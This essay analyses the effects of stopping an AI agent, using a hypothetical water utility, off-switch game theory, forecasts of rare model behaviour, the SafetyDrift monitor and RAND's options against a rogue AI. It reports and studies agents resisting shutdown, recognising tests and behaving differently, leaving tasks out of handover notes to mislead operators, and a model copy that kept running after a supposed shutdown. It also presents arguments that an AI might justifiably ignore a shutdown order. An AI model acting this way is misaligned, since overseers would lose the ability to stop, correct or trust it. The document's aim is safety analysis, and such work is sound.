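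The biggest difference is that an agent may respond to the prospect of being stopped, whereas Chernobyl's rods would have moved the same way whatever the operators had planned. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. A capable agent might resist, as some models did in the laboratory, but it might also change its behaviour in less hostile ways. If the utility's agent read an email saying that the manager planned to stop it on Tuesday, it might fill the tanks on Monday to help her, or rush through a week's electricity purchases to finish its work. Either way, last month's measurements would be a poor guide to what she would find on Tuesday.

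Industrial safety has already had to deal with intelligent human opponents. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Attackers had built it to reprogram the controllers responsible for emergency shutdown, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The attack shows why an agent should have no access to the system that stops it. Even a separate shutdown system can be a target, so the utility would need to check that its stop still worked as designed.

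Copies, logs and rollback give software an advantage that reactors and trains lack, but Knight had 97 emails recording the fault and made its losses worse with a rollback. Suppose the manager stops the agent and restores the utility's previous scheduling program. That program worked well two years ago, with the pumps and electricity prices the utility had then. If the utility has since replaced a pump or changed its tariff, the old program might run the new pump too hard or buy power at the most expensive hours. While the agent is still in charge, she can look for such problems by running the old program on tonight's data without connecting it to the pumps.

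## Methods for estimating the effects before a shutdown

Before stopping the agent, the manager could learn something about the effects by running the old scheduling program on tonight's data. Other methods examine the equipment, contracts and people around the agent, or try to forecast the agent's own behaviour. No single method covers all five ways a stop can have consequences: dependence, unfinished actions, persistent effects, reactions and the loss of valuable things.

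### Mapping what depends on the agent

Dependency mapping means listing what an agent can do, what it has started and who uses its output, then working out what happens to each item if the agent is shut down. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, advises firms to find out which critical processes contain AI models, which providers those processes rely on, and what data and systems connect to them. These steps cover dependence, but the map for an agent also has to include its work in progress.

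At the utility, the account system holds the agent's permissions, the job queue holds its unfinished tasks, and the message log shows who receives its output. A map for a stop at two in the morning might begin like this:

| What the agent holds or has started | Who relies on it | Effect of a stop at 2 a.m. | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to run the pumps | All customers | Local controls take over, using whatever settings they now have | About 10 a.m., when the tanks run low |
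| An open valve between two tanks | Houses below the lower tank | The valve stays open and the tank overflows | Soon after 3 a.m. |
| Queued bids for electricity | The electricity supplier | The utility buys power for a schedule nobody is following | 6 a.m., when the market closes |
| An hourly forecast of demand | The supplier's software | The supplier plans with an old forecast | From 3 a.m. |
| A reduced chlorine order | The treatment works | Nobody corrects the order | Next week |

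The deadlines help her most. Someone has to close the valve within the hour, but the chlorine can wait until the office opens. She can also use the deadlines to plan the order of the shutdown, dealing with the valve and the bids before she revokes the agent's access. If she waited until four, the agent would already have closed the valve itself, and she would need a different map.

In a hazard analysis, analysts start from a list like this and ask how each item could cause harm. In one widely used method, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they consider what happens if a controller fails to give a command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. If the controller fails to tell the valve to close, the houses flood. If it closes the valve when it should not, it could cut off the hospital. This method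 can reveal dangers that arise even when every part works as designed, like the one at Lac-Mégantic, where switching off a burning locomotive released the brakes.

The map should also show who can stop each part. In Perez's account, the model's supplier usually controls the model and the servers it runs on, the customer controls the agent's access to tools, and a cloud company may control the server that runs the agent's program. The manager will need a phone number for each that someone answers at any hour.

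A map can only include what the people making it know about. OpenAI found another version of its research model running six days after it thought it had shut down every version. The utility's agent might have promised the supplier something in an ordinary email, which would not appear in any job queue. The utility can reduce this problem by comparing the map with its network traffic and investigating any connection missing from the map. It also has to update the map often, because the agent creates new connections as it works.

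The utility could also easily miss a connection it shares with other firms. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio tells ITPro that firms should look for alternative models to avoid depending on one provider. The advice is sensible, although Barlet and Guccione both work for companies that sell security products. But if the utility's back-up scheduling service runs on the same supplier's model, withdrawing that model would disable both the main service and the back-up, and the utility might not be able to tell this from its own records.

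### Rehearsing the stop

A map shows that the remaining scheduler would have to take over the pumps, but not whether he could do it in time. The utility can find out with a rehearsal, a deliberate stop that is small or short enough to do little harm. Few organisations seem to have tried one. ITPro reports that 79 per cent of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast.

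The manager might begin by giving the scheduler one small tank for an hour on a quiet afternoon, then several tanks for a night. She could time his plans rather than ask him how long they take, since the people who went without language models for four days often misjudged how long their own work took. She would also see whether the local controls worked and whether the night staff trusted them. If she chose the nights at random from a list of suitable ones, she could compare them with the remaining nights to estimate the average effect of a short pause. She would need to leave a gap after each rehearsal so that the tanks could return to their usual levels.

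Fault injection is a harsher form of rehearsal. The utility could block the agent's messages to the supplier for ten minutes and see what the supplier's software does. This shows how other systems react, which the utility could only guess from a map. The utility would need the supplier's consent and a rule for ending the test, such as restoring the connection at once if the supplier starts selling the utility's power. A test is not necessarily safer than the event it imitates, since Chernobyl's reactor exploded during a safety test.

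Rehearsals are weak evidence about rare disasters. If the utility paused its agent twenty times and nothing flooded, the chance of a flood on each pause could still be as high as one in seven. Random pauses would also seldom coincide with an open valve. Simulated tests on a copy of the agent can cover such moments, and the map shows which ones to try. Like short outages, rehearsals miss effects that take a long time to appear.

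A capable agent may behave differently in a rehearsal than in a real shutdown. A copy might notice that the simulated pumps never break down or that the supplier replies too quickly. If it recognises a test, it might obey an order to stop that it would otherwise ignore. This doesn't require intelligence. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A rehearsal can also overstate resistance, because an agent that mistakes a shutdown order for part of a puzzle, as Gemini sometimes seemed to in DeepMind's experiment, might resist it more than it would resist a real one.

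This affects some results more than others. The speed at which a tank empties and the scheduler's skill do not depend on what the agent believes. The utility can therefore rely on a rehearsal for facts like these, even if it doubts what the rehearsal suggests about the agent's cooperation.

It can also make real stops look like rehearsals. Suppose the utility freezes the agent's program for a few minutes at unpredictable times each week. A real stop would begin the same way, and a frozen program cannot detect that this pause is lasting longer than the others. The agent would then have no particular reason to react differently, unless something else revealed the plan, such as an email from the manager. Over time, the agent might adapt to the pauses by finishing each transfer between tanks more quickly, which would help, or by passing its work to a program that the pauses do not affect, which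 would make it harder to stop.

### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use the small test to estimate how bad the worst cases will be in much wider use. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on its models.

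An ordinary test records whether the model misbehaved on each request. Jones and colleagues instead measured how likely it was to misbehave. They could do this by asking the same thing hundreds of times and counting the bad answers, or more cheaply by reading off the probability that the model gave to a particular bad answer. A request that the model refuses almost every time may still have a chance of one in ten thousand of getting through. The method has three steps:

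1. Measure this probability, p, for every request in the test, and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the share of requests that score higher:

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here ψ<sub>n</sub> is the score that only one request in n exceeds, and a and b are the numbers that make the line fit best.

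3. Extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the worst request in a hundred has a one in 10<sup>4</sup> chance of producing bad behaviour, and the worst in a thousand has a one in 10<sup>3</sup> chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that it will fall by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The exponent would then be 2.25 for the worst request in ten thousand, a chance of about one in 180, and about 1.7 for the worst in a hundred thousand, a chance of about one in 50. A developer who had seen no failures could then expect the worst requests to produce bad behaviour fairly often if people repeated them.

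Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. Within that margin, a forecast of 1 per cent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that used the whole distribution instead of its extreme end. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

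Another of their experiments comes closer to the manager's problem. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, copying itself elsewhere and avoiding being taken offline. One question asked whether to make changes that would shut it down for a while. Their forecasts of how likely the model was to choose the bad answer under the worst instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points. In cases where a developer would have seen no warning, because no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the average error was larger, at 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

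This method covers only one of the five routes, reactions by the system. It also assumes that the test requests have the same mix as those in real use. The manager will want to stop her agent on an unusual night, perhaps because it is behaving oddly, and a test made up of ordinary nights could miss how it would react then. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work. Chen's group found such a gap in GPT-4.1, which took risky actions far more often than it endorsed them.

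The supplier of the agent has more use for the method than a single utility. If p<sub>i</sub> is the chance that stop number i goes wrong, the chance that at least one of n stops goes wrong is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If each shutdown has a one in a thousand chance of failure, a utility that shuts down its agent once can reasonably focus on other risks. But a supplier whose customers carry out a thousand shutdowns a year has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure.

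### Warnings while the agent is running

Jones and colleagues forecast a model's behaviour over many requests. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, tried to predict whether a single agent partway through a task was about to do something harmful. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarise it and email the summary to someone outside the company. Each step can look harmless, but together they may leak data.

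Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be reversed. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. From 285 recorded runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori calculated how often an agent at each level moved to each of the others at the next step. If P is the table of these frequencies, the chance of a violation within h steps, starting from level i, is

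$$\big[P^{h}\big]_{i,\,\text{violated}}$$

An agent at the mild level had a 13 per cent chance of a violation at its next step and a 46 per cent chance within five steps. The risks differed so much between types of task that each type had its own table. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and programming the chance was below 5 per cent from any level.

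They then tested the monitor on 72 other runs, 38 of which ended in a violation. It flagged 94.7 per cent of those 38, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 11.8 per cent of the other 34. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6 per cent of the runs that ended in a violation and wrongly flagged 38.2 per cent of the others.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the type of task predicted violations about as well as the monitor did. Across all 357 runs, every communication run ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. Flagging every communication and data-handling run before it began, without looking at the agent's behaviour, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97 per cent) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 per cent). The monitor's main advantage is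 timing, since it lets an agent work until the risk rises.

The test was also narrow, since nearly all the runs used one model, Claude Sonnet, on 40 invented tasks in a simulated office. The rules depend on whether an agent sent an email after seeing sensitive data, not on what the email said, so some "violations" may have been harmless. The rules would also work poorly for the utility's agent, because an agent's exposure to data and tools can rise under them but never fall. An agent that has run for a year would have reached the top of both scales long ago, so the monitor would treat every irreversible action, even a routine purchase, as a violation. The utility would have to reset the scales for each new task.

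A better version of such a monitor could still help people decide when to stop an agent. A warning three or four steps ahead might have been early enough to stop Anthropic's model before it published its malicious package. But Dhodapkar and Pishori predict what happens if the agent continues, not what it would leave half done if someone stopped it at the warning.

### Studying scenarios and asking experts

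Nobody can rehearse the most drastic shutdowns. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by Vermeer (2025) of the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do on short notice against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. The paper lists the conditions under which each option would work and what else that option would damage.

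| Option | Intended effect | Collateral damage | Reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on | Wrecked power grids, communications and computers; possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield much of the equipment |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies of the AI cannot spread or coordinate | Disruption to finance, public safety, traffic control, industry and the military | The AI finds other routes, and existing copies keep running |
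| Releasing other AI programs | The programs use up the AI's computing power or hunt down its copies | The programs may themselves escape control | The AI may defeat them |

The pulse would be strong enough only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would look like a nuclear first strike to other countries. People would also lose the computers and electricity they might need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Vermeer thinks the effect on real electronics is probably unknowable without setting off such an explosion.

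Shutting down the internet would be hard and might take effect slowly. One approach is to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could bypass the system by using the numerical addresses directly. After the shutdown, people would have to remove the AI from infected computers without using the internet to coordinate. Physically disconnecting everything would mean dealing with more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks.

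The programs meant to fight the AI would do less damage to infrastructure, and Vermeer thinks they are relatively more likely to work, but they do not exist yet. A program powerful enough to defeat a rogue AI might need so much independence that people could not control it either. A built-in off switch would let people remove the program afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

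In this study, the damage from a shutdown is easier to predict than whether it would work. Engineers know roughly what happens to a country without electricity or the internet, whatever the AI is like, but whether the AI would survive depends on abilities that nobody can specify beforehand. Vermeer gives no probabilities and calls his analysis preliminary. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, which he expects would do less damage wherever people can identify the target. Even so, his list is enough to conclude that people should try nearly anything else before the nuclear option.

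Scenario exercises add people to this kind of analysis. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acted as senior American officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. About a week of game time passed before they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They found that they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could decide how to respond to other countries. In the later break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. An exercise like this can show which information and plans are missing, but it is much weaker evidence about what a shutdown would do, because whoever writes the scenario also decides how the world responds.

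Experts can also give estimates directly. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can reconsider after seeing the others' views. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes one in which 24 American experts judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025. They were not very optimistic about most of the measures and became more sceptical as the study went on. The study does not show whether their opinions were right, and nobody has yet tried most of these measures.

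The utility could run a small version of this exercise in an afternoon. The manager would ask the scheduler, a pump engineer and someone at the supplier to write down separately how long the water would last and what would fail first. If their answers differed widely, she would know what to rehearse next. After a few rehearsals she would also know whose estimates to trust, whereas experts on the end of civilisation can't test their estimates this way.

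### Asking the system itself

The agent may know about effects of a shutdown that no person knows of and no log records. The manager could ask it which tasks are open, what it has promised and to whom, and what it intends to do next week. The manager might learn of the plan to correct the chlorine order only by asking. The agent's answers could help identify unfinished actions and persistent effects, and could also help with the harder task of estimating what would happen if the agent continued.

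She has good reasons not to rely on the answer. The agent has already given explanations for its pumping hours that do not match the logs. A language model can give a plausible but wrong account of its own behaviour without trying to deceive. An agent trying to finish its work might also exaggerate the damage a stop would do. Asking also alerts the agent that someone is thinking about stopping it, which may change what it does next.

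The utility can avoid giving this warning by requiring the agent to write a handover note every hour, like the ones nurses write at the end of a shift. The manager could then read the latest note without asking the agent anything. She should treat it as a list of things to check. If the agent wrote that a valve is closed, she can check the position sensor, and if it wrote that it has cancelled a bid, she can check the market account.

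Checking the items in an agent's note about its open tasks will not reveal the ones it left out, but an operator can roughly estimate their number from tasks she already knows about. Suppose the logs show ten open tasks, and the agent's note lists seven of them plus fourteen that the logs missed. If the agent also listed about 70% of the tasks missing from the logs, there should be about twenty such tasks, so perhaps six are still unknown. This assumes that the agent forgets tasks at random. An agent that was hiding something would list every task it thought the operator could see and leave out the rest, which would make the estimate far too low.

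An operator could ask two copies of the agent the same questions about the effects of a shutdown, without letting the second copy see the first's answers. She could then investigate any points on which the answers differ. She would learn less from agreement, because two copies of one model can easily make the same mistake.

### What the law says about consequences

Laws on stopping AI mostly concern whether someone can stop a system, and cover little of what happens afterwards. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and some international ones. Only seven include a binding requirement to stop a system or make stopping possible, and only those of the European Union, Korea and Vietnam apply to systems in operation. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart.

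The European Union's AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state" but does not define one. A business using a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must tell the supplier or distributor and the authorities. Perez points out that the Act specifies the order in which these parties are told but not the order in which they should act. It also does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped, so a utility could comply with all these duties while its valve was still open.

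A few rules deal with particular consequences of a shutdown. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require providers to plan in advance how to end a service securely, to notify users before it ends, and to keep records if they stop it because of a major security threat. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back and how long the rollback would take to reach every place the system runs. California's PAUSE Act, which did not pass, would have required companion chatbots to stop talking to a user who expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, until a person had reviewed the case. It would also have banned the company from presenting the pause as a punishment, apparently out of concern for how a distressed person might take a sudden silence.

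California's bill SB 1047 would have required the makers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and to take into account the risk that doing so "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". According to Perez, it was the first proposal to recognise that a shutdown can do harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured openness and the reporting of incidents. SB 53, which California passed that year, requires developers to report serious safety incidents but gives nobody the power to interrupt a model.

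The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down the most powerful AI systems. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, and Lieu, its sponsor, hoped to pass it before the end of the year.

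If it does not pass by early January, when the new Congress begins, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be part of the House leadership by then, since Democrats won both chambers in November. But Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is not yet clear what the Democrats' work on AI will look like.

The bill is the only proposal Perez examined that would require companies to preserve a model's weights and operating data when they carry out a stop. This would protect the evidence and make it possible to reverse the decision. The bill lists several measures, from cutting off a particular use to a complete shutdown, but doesn't specify the order in which to apply them. It also covers only incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began inside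 a test.

The AI Emergency Button Act is no closer to becoming law. ITPro reports that on 16 September 2026 the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill with that name. Eight days later, Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced a separate bill with the same name in the House.

Official advice may reach the utility sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026 and intends to replace it with formal guidance. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* article reports that the centre wants organisations to identify ways an agent could fail, and to keep an emergency shutdown so they can quickly "pull the plug". The utility could follow both recommendations together by treating the emergency shutdown as one of the possible failures. It would then have to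 write down which valves, bids and orders a sudden stop would leave open, and who would deal with each.

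## Choosing between stopping and continuing under deep uncertainty

Even if the utility carefully maps and rehearses a stop, the manager will have to choose without being sure how either option would turn out. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, can help her, but its advice is less definite if she has no probabilities she trusts.

### The off-switch game

The best-known model of a shutdown decision looks at it from the machine's side. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for one person, but which is unsure what that is. The person knows how good the robot's plan would be for her, though she cannot write out all her preferences in advance. The robot moves first and has three options:

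1. Carry out the plan without giving her a chance to intervene. The result is worth U to her, and U may be negative.
2. Tell her the plan and wait. She either lets the robot go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.
3. Switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the utility's agent wants to drain a reservoir to save money. In this invented example, the plan has a 0.9 probability of being worth 10 points and a 0.1 probability of being worth −100, because a hospital may need the water. If the agent acts at once, it scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. If it switches itself off, it scores 0. If it waits for the manager to decide, and she knows exactly what the hospital needs, she will allow the plan when it is good and block it when it is bad, so the agent scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

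In general, the robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}$$

where π(U) is the chance that the person lets a plan worth U go ahead. If she always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, even if the robot is already fairly confident in its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The gain depends on the link between her choice and the plan's value. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting for it would not help.

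People make mistakes, of course. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that covers a person who errs at any given rate. If the manager is wrong in a fraction e of cases, she sometimes blocks the good plan and sometimes allows the bad one, so waiting is worth

$$0.9(1-e)(10) + 0.1\,e\,(-100) = 9 - 19e$$

This falls below zero once e exceeds about 0.47, and above that the agent would do better to switch itself off. So a manager who is wrong four times in ten is still worth consulting, but only because the agent would do so badly without her.

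*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which the assistant needs less help. It is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking an infallible Alice first raises this only to 40.5. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or she is fooling herself, booking without asking is better.

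Sometimes we would want an AI system to ignore a person's attempt to shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and others that obedience can conflict with good outcomes when the human is not perfectly rational. But an agent with strange beliefs about what people want will also confidently ignore their instructions. Neth objects that designers turned to the off-switch game because they could not specify human preferences correctly, and they will probably find it just as hard to specify the right beliefs about those preferences.

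Designers can't simply make the agent very unsure, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty strengthens the agent's incentive to wait but eventually makes it less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the human and the agent know different things

The original game gives the person all the relevant knowledge. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, divide the knowledge between the two players. In their main example, an assistant has some code that should delete a woman's unwanted files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

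| Her computer | Value of running old-style code | Value of running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user should refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, and together they average 1 point. Even though both want the same thing and she makes no mistakes, they do better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. Their average then rises to 7/4 points, and she can infer from the question that the code is new-style.

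Giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues did find one simple case, in which a player who knows everything the other knows can make the decision alone.

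Neither the manager nor her agent is in that position. She knows about the hospital, and the agent knows what it has arranged with the supplier. Garber's results suggest that an agent acting without permission may have a good reason, but the manager cannot tell from the action alone whether it does. The model also assumes a single decision, questions that carry no penalty, and a perfectly rational human.

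### When stopping has a cost

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of being off at zero and say this loses no generality. That is mathematically correct if U means the difference in value between carrying out the plan and being off. But then anyone who always judges U correctly must already know what a stop would bring, which the sceptic says nobody can know.

Later versions of the game give the off state its own value. In Garber's model, this value can vary with the situation, although the file example keeps it at zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats the off state as the status quo, like the best risotto recipe a cook already knows when a robot suggests a new one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to make an agent with any goal accept a shutdown, but the method relies on the agent's original goal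 to prevent harm from the shutdown itself.

The cook knows how her old recipe tastes, but the manager is unsure how a stop would go. Suppose she faces these options, again with invented numbers:

| Choice | Likely result (probability 0.9) | Bad result (probability 0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +10 | −100 | −1 |
| Stop | −0.5 | −40 | −4.45 |

Suppose too that the agent's soundness doesn't affect how well the shutdown goes. Stopping was the better choice when being off was worth zero, but continuing looks better now that being off has negative value.

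Before choosing, the manager could try to learn more. The value of information is how much learning a given fact first would improve her outcome on average. If she learns how stopping would go, she will stop when the outcome is −0.5 and continue when it is −40. Her expected outcome is then 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.55, which is 0.45 better than continuing without learning anything. If she instead learns how continuing would go, she will continue when the outcome is +10 and stop when it is −100. Her expected outcome is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−4.45) = 8.555, an improvement of 9.555.

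With these numbers, finding out whether the agent is faulty is worth over twenty times as much as finding out what the stop would do. Once she knows how continuing would turn out, predicting the effects of stopping would add nothing, because the value of a stop, good or bad, lies between −100 and +10, the two possible results of continuing. Someone can therefore know little about the consequences of a shutdown and still choose well.

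She does not need perfect information about the agent either. A test that caught 80 per cent of faults and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of sound agents would be worth about 6.3 points, two-thirds of the value of perfect information.

If the bad result of continuing is worse than −134.5, stopping becomes the better choice without further information. At exactly −134.5, the two options are equally good, and learning how the stop would go is worth 3.6 points instead of 0.45, because information helps most when the choice is close.

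Whether the two risks are connected also matters. Suppose a faulty agent has also run the tanks down, so that stopping would go badly exactly when continuing would. With the original figures, learning how the stop would go is then worth 6 points, because the manager would also learn whether the agent is faulty. Checking the tank levels would help her with both questions.

### Keeping options open

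The manager may not trust a figure like one in ten, because she has never seen this kind of agent develop a fault. The true chance could be one in a hundred or one in three. She can still calculate the chance above which stopping is better. If p is the chance that continuing goes badly, continuing is worth 10 − 110p on average, which puts the threshold at about 13 per cent. Given her uncertainty, the true chance could be above or below that.

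A result from environmental economics suggests looking for a reversible option. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness. People who preserve it this year can still build on it next year, whereas building on it destroys the wilderness permanently. If they may learn more about its worth in the meantime, preserving it has an extra value that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

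Suppose the manager can pause the agent for a day at a loss of 1 point, find out for certain whether it is faulty, and restart it if it is not. Pausing is then worth 9 − 14.45p, which is better than either continuing or stopping for good whenever p is between about 1 and 93 per cent, so she hardly needs to know p. The result depends on the pause losing few points, the investigation being reliable and the restart working. She can check all three without predicting the agent's behaviour.

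The most serious objection is that people may learn nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can learn only by developing it, the argument may favour a small development. The same problem partly applies to an agent. The utility can read the agent's logs and settings during a pause, but these won't reveal a fault that appears only in live electricity trading. Running a copy on simulated data might reveal it, though less reliably.

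Stopping and continuing can also both be irreversible. The OECD notes that money spent on a policy may be as hard to recover as what the policy protects, for instance if it buys equipment with only one use. Stopping may destroy evidence or flood houses, while an agent that continues may publish a malicious package that nobody can recall. To keep options open, the manager therefore has to compare how much each choice rules out. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends Garber's model by penalising any opening move by the agent that permanently removes future options. The manager could apply much the same test to her own choices, and it would count heavily against deleting the weights but only slightly against a pause.

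### Consequences nobody can foresee

These calculations cover perhaps a month, but the effects of a choice last much longer. Suppose the manager stops the agent and calls the scheduler in at midnight. The scheduler sleeps through the next day and misses a dinner where he would have met his future wife. The children they would have had, and all their descendants, never exist. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are ignorant of nearly all such effects. He concluded that consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by their consequences, cannot guide anyone.

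A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) agrees with Lenman that nobody can predict the long-term effects, but treats them as neutral on balance. The article concedes that this principle has no independent defence, but argues that any practical reasoning would be impossible without it. *Clues for Consequentialists* draws on statistical theory to reply that some patterns of action tend to have better results, so people have good reason to follow them.

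Suppose the foreseeable effects make stopping better by 5 points, while the unforeseeable ones are equally likely to favour stopping or continuing, typically by about 1,000 points. Stopping is still better by 5 points on average, but it would have the better outcome in only about 50.2 per cent of cases. Someone who could later see every consequence would therefore often find that the right decision had turned out worse.

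The philosopher Hilary Greaves limited this reply in 2016 by distinguishing simple from complex cluelessness. The scheduler's missed dinner is a simple case, since nothing suggests that the people who now won't exist would have made the world better or worse. In a complex case, there are reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Withdrawing a leading model worldwide might make developers more careful. It might also send customers to less careful developers, and some companies did turn to rivals when Fable 5 disappeared. We have no grounds to assume that these two effects are equal. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

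Cluelessness is no more an argument against a shutdown than against letting the system run, or against everyday decisions. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares the title of Lenman's paper, argues that invisible high stakes do not undermine ordinary judgments of expected value. This seems right for the utility, because a flood in the houses below the lower tank is a definite reason against stopping at two o'clock, and no distant effect is a definite reason for it. The argument is less convincing for permanently withdrawing a system that millions of people use, where the effects that are hard to weigh may also be the largest.

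### Precaution and "stop if in doubt"

Precautionary reasoning gives priority to avoiding the worst outcomes, even when nobody knows how likely they are. Governments adopted a well-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stricter version, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Under this rule, the manager would stop, because the worst result of stopping in her table (−40) is better than the worst result of continuing (−100). She would not need any probabilities to decide.

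The main objection is that the precaution also has a worst case. If a badly timed stop could leave a hospital without water, a loss of 150 points, then under the same rule the manager would have to keep the agent running, however unlikely that result was. Her decision then depends on which disasters she thinks of. Vermeer's first option against a rogue AI, exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude, shows how dangerous a precaution can be.

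Another difficulty, Neth notes, is that rules giving special weight to bad outcomes, or using ranges of probabilities instead of single probabilities, can lead an agent to refuse free information because it might be misleading. People who follow such rules face the same problem. With the test that catches 80 per cent of faults, there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent is faulty and the test clears it. A manager who gave that possibility enough weight might prefer to stop the agent without looking at the result.

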